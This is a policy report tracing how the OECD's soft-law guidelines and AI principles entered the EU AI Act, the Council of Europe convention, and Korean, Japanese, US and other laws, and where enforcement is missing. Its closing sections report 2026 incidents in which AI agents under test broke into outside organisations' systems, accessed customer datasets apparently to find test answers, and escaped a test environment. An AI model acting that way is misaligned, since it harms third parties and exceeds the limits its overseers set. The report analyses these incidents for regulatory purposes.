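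Abbott and Snidal expect governments to choose hard law when they have much to gain from co-operation and much to lose if others cheat. They expect soft law when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, or the subject is politically sensitive. Bribery fits the conditions for hard law well. Security fits neither set of conditions especially well, but a country gains from protecting its own computers even if its neighbours don't protect theirs, so it has less reason to demand a treaty. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) add that soft law is enough where governments only need a common reference point. They also argue that a penalty for breaking international law usually hurts the offender without compensating anyone, so governments that expect some breaches may prefer rules with weaker penalties. The argument about penalties is hard to test on the OECD guidelines because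 it depends on how many breaches the negotiators expected.

Defenders of soft law claim that it is easier to negotiate and lets governments be more ambitious because they needn't fear enforcement. The bribery case partly supports the claim about negotiation. Governments took only six months to negotiate the binding convention, but they had spent three years on the recommendations that preceded it. The cryptography case contradicts the claim about ambition. Nobody could have enforced an OECD endorsement of key escrow, yet governments still refused to give one. A non-binding text can matter if a government uses it to win a domestic policy argument.

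Abbott and Snidal also describe soft law that later leads to binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack accept that this happens, but argue that scholars draw too many of their examples from subjects on which the United States and the EU agree, and rely too much on the prisoner's dilemma. In a search they cite, more than 3,000 legal articles mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, but only 75 mentioned the "Battle of the Sexes", a game in which both sides want a common rule and each prefers its own. Inspections and penalties can help solve a prisoner's dilemma, but they can't settle whose rule to adopt. For example, American and European companies both gained from an agreed way to transfer personal data, and the dispute was about how much protection it should require. The EU won several concessions because it could stop the transfers.

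Shaffer and Pollack expect that when powerful governments disagree, they will reach vague agreements that take no side, or try to move the question to a more favourable organisation. The cryptography guidelines match the first prediction closely. The second also has some support, since the United States sought tighter export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement after failing to get the OECD to endorse escrow. But Britain and France sided with the United States on escrow, so the disagreement was not simply between America and Europe.

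Shaffer and Pollack quote the political scientist Daniel Drezner's stronger claim that agreement between the United States and the EU is necessary and sufficient for successful international regulation. The history of the guidelines fits this claim poorly. Both sides supported the security principles, but no binding international agreement based on them followed. They disagreed about general privacy statutes, yet 172 countries had data privacy laws by 2025, many with European features. Drezner could reply that these statutes are similar but unevenly enforced, so they are not yet successful regulation.

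The opposite worry is that soft law delays or replaces binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack go further and argue that governments sometimes promote soft law to undermine existing binding rules. American privacy policy offers some support for the milder claim, since the government promoted corporate endorsements of the guidelines and showed little interest in legislation. But Congress had already declined to create a privacy regulator in 1974, so the United States might well have had no general privacy statute anyway. In the bribery case, starting with a recommendation succeeded where starting with a binding agreement had failed. Soft law seems to have helped governments prepare for legislation when they wanted it, though it was also a convenient substitute for governments that didn't want to legislate.

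Soft law can also acquire legal force from a treaty made elsewhere. Shaffer and Pollack's example is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that issues voluntary food standards. Under a World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in 1995, countries that follow these standards are presumed to comply with its rules. That year the United States forced a vote on standards for five growth hormones used in cattle and won 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. It soon brought a trade case against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. Governments began sending more diplomats and trade officials to what had been meetings of food experts. One committee had 10 such officials in 1992 and 41 in 2001. None of the three OECD guidelines acquired a similar link to an international court or tribunal. Such a link would probably have made governments much less willing to agree on them.

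### The conditions that survive

Two conditions hold up best as explanations of how a recommendation becomes law. The first is that the recommendation contains a duty specific enough for a parliament to enact. The cryptography guidelines had no such duty on access to encrypted data, and the multinational guidelines had no detailed due diligence process until 2011. This condition isn't sufficient, since the UN guidelines met it without becoming law.

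The second condition is that a government or bloc with a large market loses something when other countries don't legislate, and can make those countries lose something too. The EU could withhold data, and the United States could embarrass its allies over bribery. American power was not enough in cryptography, because other governments expected key escrow to harm their own companies and citizens. This condition explains the spread of rules better than their origin, and Australia's 1988 privacy act is an exception to it. The evidence that earlier statutes, easy checking and a lack of opposition mattered is weaker, since each has at least one clear counterexample.

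The resulting powers are more likely to be used when regulators have staff and can impose fines, as the contrast between Japan's old ministries and the French or Irish privacy authorities suggests. International reviews help less than their supporters might hope. After its 2013 bribery review, Belgium changed its laws to extend the time limit for prosecutions and the liability of companies. By its next review, it had convicted five individuals and sanctioned no companies, according to the Belga News Agency's *OECD*.

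## How the AI principles have entered laws and treaties

Wording from the OECD's AI recommendation appears in the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty and several American statutes. In most of these cases, legislators took the OECD's definition of an AI system but drew the legal duties from other sources. The AI principles contain few duties that a parliament can copy, which makes them harder to turn into law.

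### Definitions, principles and duties

Suppose a city's housing office uses two computer programs to handle benefit claims. One rejects every applicant whose income is above a limit that officials entered. The other has learned from thousands of past claims to estimate which new ones are fraudulent. A definition determines whether a law on AI covers either program. A principle sets an aim, such as letting people challenge what an AI system decides about them. A duty requires the office, or the company that sold it the software, to do something specific, such as giving a rejected applicant the main reasons.

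If parliament copies only the OECD's definition of an AI system, the office's fraud program falls under that definition, but the office doesn't have to change how it uses the program. A principle in a national strategy doesn't entitle the tenant to an explanation either. Companies have little reason to oppose borrowing the definition, because it requires very little of them.

### One definition in three texts

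The table splits the OECD's November 2023 definition of an AI system into seven parts, much as the law firm CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* does with the EU version.

| Part | OECD recommendation | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Council of Europe convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "machine-based system" | Same | Same |
| Purpose | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same | Same |
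| Method | "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate outputs | Same | Same |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same | Same |
| Effect | Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | A separate sentence notes that systems vary in autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | As in the OECD text |
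| Adaptiveness | The same separate sentence notes that systems vary in this too | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | As in the OECD text |

The fraud program is an AI system under all three texts because it infers from a claim how likely fraud is, but the income check is not one, at least in Europe. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention (2024) distinguishes AI from simpler software that automatically carries out rules written entirely by people, and the AI Act makes the same distinction.

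Only the EU changed the OECD's definition of an AI system in a way that could matter in court. The OECD only notes that autonomy varies, but the EU made autonomy part of the definition, so a company could argue that a program with no independence from its operator falls outside the AI Act. Adaptiveness is optional in the EU text, so a model that stops learning once it is on sale still counts as an AI system. The Council of Europe's "may influence" probably means the same as "can influence", since the equally official French version uses "peuvent", which can mean either.

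With a common definition, a company that sells the fraud program in several countries can work out once whether it is selling AI. The AI Act's drafters gave similar reasons. According to the European Commission's copy of *Recital 12*, the definition should closely follow the work of international organisations to promote legal certainty and "international convergence". The recital does not name the OECD, but the Council of Europe's drafters state that their own definition comes from the OECD's latest revision.

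The same words can still come to mean different things, because no court has authority over all three texts. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the words mean in the AI Act. Parties to the convention may specify the definition further in their own law, provided they don't narrow it. The OECD (2024) presents its definition as applying to the recommendation, not to every law on AI.

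### Who copied whom

The OECD's original 2019 definition described an AI system as a machine-based system that could pursue "a given set of human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it reused the phrase about human-defined objectives and added "content" to the outputs. In the member states' version of December 2022, AI systems "infer" how to reach their objectives. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 introduced "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments".

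All of these changes appear in the definition the OECD adopted in November 2023. Of its main additions, only adaptiveness after deployment was missing from the EU drafts. A Digital Watch news item, *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*, reported at the time that the OECD expected the EU to put the new wording into its law. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act a month later and used nearly all of the new wording, but their phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" matches the 2019 OECD text that the new definition had replaced.

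The EU took the AI Act's definition of AI from the OECD, but it had supplied much of the wording itself, so the Act would very probably have had a similar definition without the OECD. The OECD made a larger difference outside the EU, because American, Japanese and Korean officials had accepted the same definition and could use it at home without appearing to copy the EU.

### The G20 principles

The G20 was the first body to take up the principles themselves, and its leaders welcomed its version in Osaka in June 2019, according to the OECD. The G20 text reproduces the OECD's five principles and five recommendations to governments. G20 members supported the principles but only took note of the recommendations.

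The G20's adoption of the principles brought them to China, India and Russia, none of which had accepted the OECD text. It did not legally bind these countries, and the G20 has no staff or court that could check on them. The G20 adopted the 2019 wording, so the OECD's later passages on disinformation and on overriding dangerous systems did not automatically become part of the G20 version.

### The EU AI Act

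The AI Act is the most extensive AI statute in any OECD jurisdiction. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, and requires disclosure when people are dealing with chatbots or AI-generated images. It leaves most other AI systems alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots.

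The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

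| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; most penalties, but no fines for those providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including openness about AI; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban; marking of artificial content by systems already on sale before August |
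| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The eight original bans cover practices such as social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. The ninth covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

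Late technical standards were one reason for delaying the high-risk duties. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so it doesn't have to interpret the act alone. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. There was no standard for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not yet requested one. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code doesn't bring the same legal presumption.

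The delay can be criticized from two sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU postponed requirements it should have reconsidered. For the tenant, the problem is the delay itself. The act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, and benefit claims are on the high-risk list, but those rules will not cover her case until December 2027.

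Transparency duties were largely not postponed. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that they have applied since 2 August 2026, although other deadlines were extended. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. This requirement is close to the OECD's principle that people should be aware of their interactions with AI systems.

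### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

From August 2025, providers of general-purpose models had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models also had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The rules became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Until then, the Commission could not punish providers for breaking them. The rules therefore passed the duty test in August 2025 and the power test in August 2026.

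The European Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to correct a breach, which can include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. It can also fine providers that act intentionally or negligently. *Article 101*, the Commission's annotated copy of the provision on fines, lists four grounds: breaking the act's rules, withholding information or supplying misleading information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access for an evaluation.

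The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also take into account commitments the provider has made under a code of practice, which gives those voluntary commitments some legal effect. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

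National authorities enforce much of the rest of the act, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger share of the work. Fines are highest for banned practices, at up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. Breaches of most other duties can cost up to 3% or €15 million, and misleading the authorities up to 1% or €7.5 million. The 7% maximum exceeds the GDPR's 4%.

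There is much less evidence that these duties came from the OECD. For its principles, the act refers to ethics guidelines that a Commission-appointed expert group published in April 2019, six weeks before the OECD adopted its recommendation. The two sets of principles overlap, but the EU already had its own. The act's method for high-risk systems, in which a manufacturer tests a product against set requirements before selling it, comes from decades of EU law on goods such as toys and machinery. The OECD influenced the act's scope, but no known drafting record credits it with the penalties or the main duties.

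### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and its links to the OECD are the clearest of any instrument in this area because its drafters recorded their sources. They took the definition of an AI system from the OECD and also used its latest work to list the stages of a system's life, from planning to retirement.

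The drafters' statement about the principles is weaker. It lists the AI recommendation among the instruments they took into account, along with texts from UNESCO, the G7, the EU and the Council of Europe itself. Several of those texts contain similar principles, so a match between the convention and the OECD text doesn't show which text the drafters relied on. The Council of Europe's own committee had already proposed elements for a treaty in December 2021.

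The Council of Europe's convention (2024) uses "shall" where the OECD uses "should". For example, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to ensure transparency and oversight, and to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These duties fall on states, and "maintain" allows a government to rely on laws it already has. According to the explanatory report, the convention is not meant to create new human rights.

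The convention's principles apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so they would cover the housing office's fraud program even if a contractor ran it. For other companies, each government chooses between applying the principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, so the convention adds little to what the Act already requires of them. The convention also exempts national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use.

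The Council of Europe's AI treaty had 21 signatories by June 2026, when Albania signed, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States (Council of Europe, 2026). But signing does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. In October 2026, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed only one ratification, which the EU had deposited on 15 May.

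The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month wait, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's privacy treaty, took more than four years to enter into force after signature.

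### Korea and Japan

Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, a category that includes uses in health care, lending and recruitment. Providers of high-impact systems must manage risks and arrange human supervision, and developers of the largest models have separate safety duties. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop breaches.

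The act's definition of an AI system combines both OECD versions. It mentions inference and adaptability, as the 2023 text does, and predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect "real" environments for a "given" objective, as the 2019 text does. This mixture is hard to explain unless the drafters worked from the OECD's definition or from another law that had copied it. The act's duties resemble the EU's more closely, but the maximum fine is much lower, at 30 million won (about $20,000). The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

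Japan's act on AI, fully in force since September 2025, mainly promotes research and use. Companies are supposed to co-operate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it can't fine anyone under the act. The act defines AI by its ability to replace human cognition, reasoning and judgement, a definition that shows no obvious OECD influence. The OECD reports that Japan has referred to the principles in major policy initiatives, including discussions in its AI Strategy Council.

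Japan also influenced the OECD's principles. It proposed principles for AI research to the G7 in April 2016, before the OECD began its own work on AI that year, and it chaired the G20 when the group adopted the principles in 2019. Similarities between Japanese policy and the OECD text may therefore reflect Japan's contribution to it.

### Britain

The British government published five principles for AI in March 2023, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. It presented them as building on the OECD's principles, and the OECD counts them among the frameworks that reflect its text. They borrow more clearly from the OECD than the AI Act does, but Britain gave them no legal force. It asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields and chose not to immediately impose a statutory duty on regulators to consider them.

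A lender whose AI system discriminates against women can still break British equality law, and the data protection authority can fine it for misusing personal data. Neither the law nor the authority's power to fine depends on the AI principles. In July 2024 a new government promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### The United States

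Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition of AI almost word for word, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act organises federal research and places no duties on companies that sell AI, so the definition has had little regulatory effect. The federal standards institute, NIST, also used an OECD system for classifying AI in its risk management framework, which is voluntary for companies.

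Some US states have gone further and put the OECD's wording into law. In 2024 California adopted a standard definition of AI for several of its laws, which includes the OECD's phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Colorado's 2024 AI act and Texas's 2025 act use very similar wording. The states could have taken it from the EU or from one another, but it originated with the OECD.

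California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses the same wording and has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the strictest on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The OECD's principles on safety and accountability cover similar subjects but contain no threshold, deadline or requirement to publish a plan. California's legislators took these from the state's own debates about frontier models.

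The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states with rules his administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the fate of California's act depends on Congress and the courts. The AI recommendation calls for rules that work across jurisdictions but doesn't specify who should write them, so it supports neither side.

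### Brazil and Peru

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024, with risk categories like the EU's and fines of up to 50 million reais (about $8 million at the time) or 2% of revenue. The bill's definition of AI closely follows the OECD's 2023 text but refers to "virtual, physical or real" environments, combining the OECD's newer word, "physical", with its older one, "real". The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

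Peru, which like Brazil adheres to the AI principles but is not an OECD member, enacted a law to promote AI in July 2023. The law's definition of an AI system is much like the OECD's 2019 definition, and both refer to objectives set by humans and effects on real or virtual environments. Peru was already a candidate for OECD membership, which gave its legislators a reason to use the organisation's language. The OECD changed its definition four months later, which left the old one in Peru's law.

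### Scores on the first three tests

The second column distinguishes the definition from the principles because a law can include one without the other. The scores for Britain, federal policy and Brazil are as of the end of 2025.

| Text | Does it cite or copy the OECD text? | Is there a legal duty? | Does someone have power to enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 principles | Yes, the principles | No | No |
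| EU AI Act | Yes, the definition | Yes, though most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later | Yes, the Commission and national authorities |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, the definition; the principles are one source among several | Not until it enters into force, and then for states | No court or fines; the parties review one another's progress |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, the definition | Yes | Yes, with low fines that the government has suspended |
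| Japan's AI act | Not in the definition; officials cite the principles in policy | Only a general duty to co-operate | The government can investigate and advise |
| British principles | Yes, the principles | No | Only under other laws |
| US federal law | Yes, the definition of 2019 | None for AI companies in the 2021 act | No |
| California's frontier AI act | Yes, the definition | Yes | Yes, the attorney general |
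| Brazil's bill | Yes, the definition | No | No |

Britain and the G20 borrowed the principles most openly, but neither attached a duty to them. The laws with substantial penalties, in the EU and California, took a definition from the OECD. The recommendation wasn't detailed enough for governments that wanted to regulate AI companies, and others could repeat its principles without committing themselves to anything.

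### Which principles have become duties

The transparency principle has gone furthest into law. The EU and Korea both require companies to tell people about certain AI systems, and California makes large developers publish information about their safety plans. The principle's most demanding part, that people should get enough information to challenge a decision, is mostly still to come in AI-specific law, although data protection and administrative law already give people that information in some cases.

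Parts of the safety principle are now binding in the EU and California for developers of the most capable models. From December 2027, the EU will also impose detailed accountability requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and the tracing of data and decisions. The principle on human rights and fairness has led to the EU's bans on certain AI practices, but people who are discriminated against by an AI system usually have to rely on equality laws that predate the OECD's recommendation.

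None of these statutes makes inclusive growth and well-being a general duty for AI companies. Under the principle, companies should pursue benefits such as less inequality and a healthier environment, but a regulator would struggle to decide how much a particular company had to contribute to either. The principle appears in strategies and preambles, and governments act on it mainly by funding research and training.

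The EU's AI Act has a close counterpart to the OECD's provision on overriding dangerous systems. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar, which settles most of what the OECD text leaves open. The similarity is a misleading measure of the OECD's influence, because the Commission had included the stop button in its proposal of April 2021, three years before the OECD added its own provision.

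## How companies apply the AI principles and where enforcement is missing

Many duties under the new AI laws have not taken effect, so companies still apply the OECD's principles mostly through voluntary reports, guidance, certificates and conditions in contracts. In 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into other organisations' computers while the agents' developers were testing them. The incidents tested what authorities can do when voluntary methods fail.

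### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, in talks named after Hiroshima. The code builds on the OECD's principles and lists 11 actions, such as testing a system before release and publishing its limitations. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether organisations follow the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the result, a set of questions that organisations answer publicly. Twenty-five organisations answered them in 2025.

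The OECD launched a simpler second version in May 2026. It adds questions about AI agents and distinguishes between organisations that build models, build applications or only use them. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the questions cover seven themes, including risk evaluation, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. Several questions combine tick-boxes with space for a description, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see what each one means by it.

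By 30 November 2026, 35 organisations had reported under the second version, according to the OECD's public list. Ten were French, eight Japanese, seven American and four Canadian. They include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Many of the others use AI or sell applications rather than train the most capable models.

More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to complete a report (OECD, 2026), and about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Amazon and SoftBank, which both reported in 2025, had pledged but not yet reported again. The French developer Mistral AI had also pledged but has never reported. They still have time, because the OECD will include reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers appear on neither the list of reports nor the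 list of pledges. The Chinese developers may be absent because China is not in the G7, but that would not explain the absence of Meta and xAI, which are American.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* examined 31 reports and found that 26 of the reporting organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of them described specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model. The wider assessment matters because a model with access to a company's payments is much more dangerous than the same model when it can only draft letters. The reports were voluntary and self-written, and organisations that chose to report are probably more careful than those that didn't.

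Nobody verifies the answers. The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. OpenAI's latest report is for the third quarter of 2026, when its agents attacked another company. The OECD published it on 2 October without reviewing it, as it does with all reports.

### The case for voluntary reporting

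Companies that sell in many countries face different national rules on AI. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argues that these differences are the main regulatory obstacle to responsible AI and that a common reporting framework would help. Salesforce has an interest in this argument because it sells AI agents and contributed to the framework's second version, but the problem is real.

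Some of the work also overlaps with legal duties. The French research centre CeSIA compared the Hiroshima questions with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by two CeSIA researchers, reports that 80% of the questions concern subjects that the EU rules cover. Of those, 58% (about 46% of all the questions) align at least partly with EU requirements. A company can reuse evidence it prepared for the EU, and the public can see some of it, whereas much of what companies give European regulators is confidential.

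Voluntary schemes can also change quickly. The OECD took about 15 months to replace the first version of its scheme with one that covers agents, while the European standards bodies were still late with most of the technical standards for the AI Act. Participants also reported internal benefits from preparing their answers, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD saw "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency" in the first round, but 20 organisations that volunteered are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

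A Hiroshima report contains much more information than the endorsements that American companies gave the privacy guidelines in the 1980s. Outsiders can compare what a company wrote with what it later did. But the company still decides what to write and can stop reporting at any time.

### Due diligence guidance

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published guidance on how companies should look for and deal with harm from AI, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance applies both the AI principles and the older guidelines for multinational enterprises. The OECD's summary sets out six steps, which are easiest to understand through the example of a company that sells a city housing office a program for detecting fraudulent benefit claims.

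The company first adopts a policy and makes somebody responsible for it. It then looks for possible harm and might find that the program wrongly flags people whose income changes from month to month. Next, it corrects the fault or stops selling the program. It checks whether the correction worked, tells the people affected what it has done, and helps put the harm right where appropriate, for example by helping tenants recover lost benefits.

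The guidance also covers companies that supply money, data or computing power, and companies that only use AI, such as banks and hospitals. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the civil society network OECD Watch, welcomes this breadth and the emphasis on consulting people whom AI affects. But it criticises the OECD for not listing the many ways AI can harm people, workers and the environment, and for not warning about repressive governments that use AI. The guidance therefore gives companies less help than it could in identifying the likely problems with their own products.

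The guidance is voluntary, but it connects the AI principles to the complaint procedure under the multinational guidelines. A tenants' group could complain to a national contact point and cite the guidance as the standard the company should have met. The contact point could publish a critical finding but could not penalise the company. Norway comes closer to enforcement because its consumer authority might use the guidance to interpret the due diligence duty in the Transparency Act.

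### Certificates, the NIST framework and purchasing rules

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. Certification works much as it does for information security, with 38 controls for an organisation to choose from. Unlike the security standard, ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society.

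Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, and later disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Auditors examine a company's process and do not predict what a model will do, so the break-ins don't show that the auditors made a mistake. A certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, for which European standards bodies wrote a separate standard on quality management.

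The American standards institute NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's. Under the framework's four functions, a company assigns responsibilities ("govern"), establishes where a system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), tests it ("measure") and decides what to do about the risks ("manage"). NIST doesn't certify or register companies that follow the framework, so nobody knows how many do.

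State laws have given the NIST framework some legal effect. Texas's 2025 AI act gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. California's frontier AI act requires large developers to describe how they take national and international standards into account. Companies in both states can still ignore the framework, but in Texas they may lose the defence.

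Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. Rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 require federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, arrange human oversight and let people appeal. Agencies must stop using systems that fall short, unless a senior official grants a waiver. They must also write many of these requirements into supplier contracts. The European Commission offers model contract clauses for buying AI, but public bodies don't have to use them.

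Purchasing rules affect companies without new legislation, but they protect people outside the contract only indirectly. The federal rules do not generally bind a city housing office in the United States, because it is not a federal agency. Even if the office copied them into its contract with the maker of the fraud program, normally only the office, not the tenant, could enforce that contract. A new administration can also replace the rules, as happened in April 2025 to rules the Biden administration had issued only a year earlier.

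### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents had carried out the attack while taking part in an internal cybersecurity test. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for answers to the test.

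Other developers have reported similar incidents. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at three organisations, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

OpenAI did not have to report the incident under California's frontier AI act, because the act treats "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the case shows a need for better rules on sharing information. A federal bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would partly meet that need. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that developers would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical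 incident do not require any harm.

The EU imposes a broader reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had such a duty for general-purpose AI in July 2025. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

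In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI did not report it. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted the act required a report. In May, however, the Commission could not yet fine anyone for not reporting.

### Whether the AI Act covers research and testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers a test that damages someone else's systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of the rules.

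The argument for exemption is that the AI Act regulates products, and a model that a company has never sold or released is not obviously a product. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is "product legislation" built around placing something on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack may not count as such testing.

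The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a model can be dangerous in the laboratory, before any assessment that begins at release. The exemption is also hard to apply to a model already on sale, and OpenAI's agents ran partly on one, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not released the other model they used.

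The unreleased model matters more, because OpenAI's technical report says an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the act may cover models a company uses only internally. A recital in the act gives this view some support, suggesting that a provider's own model is exempt only if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an internal model to build its next commercial one might not qualify for this exemption, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

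The AI Office has so far only asked questions. It first sent requests to more than 30 providers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Its general questions covered security, testing by outsiders and how companies monitor the use of their models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes such requests as the first of three increasingly severe powers.

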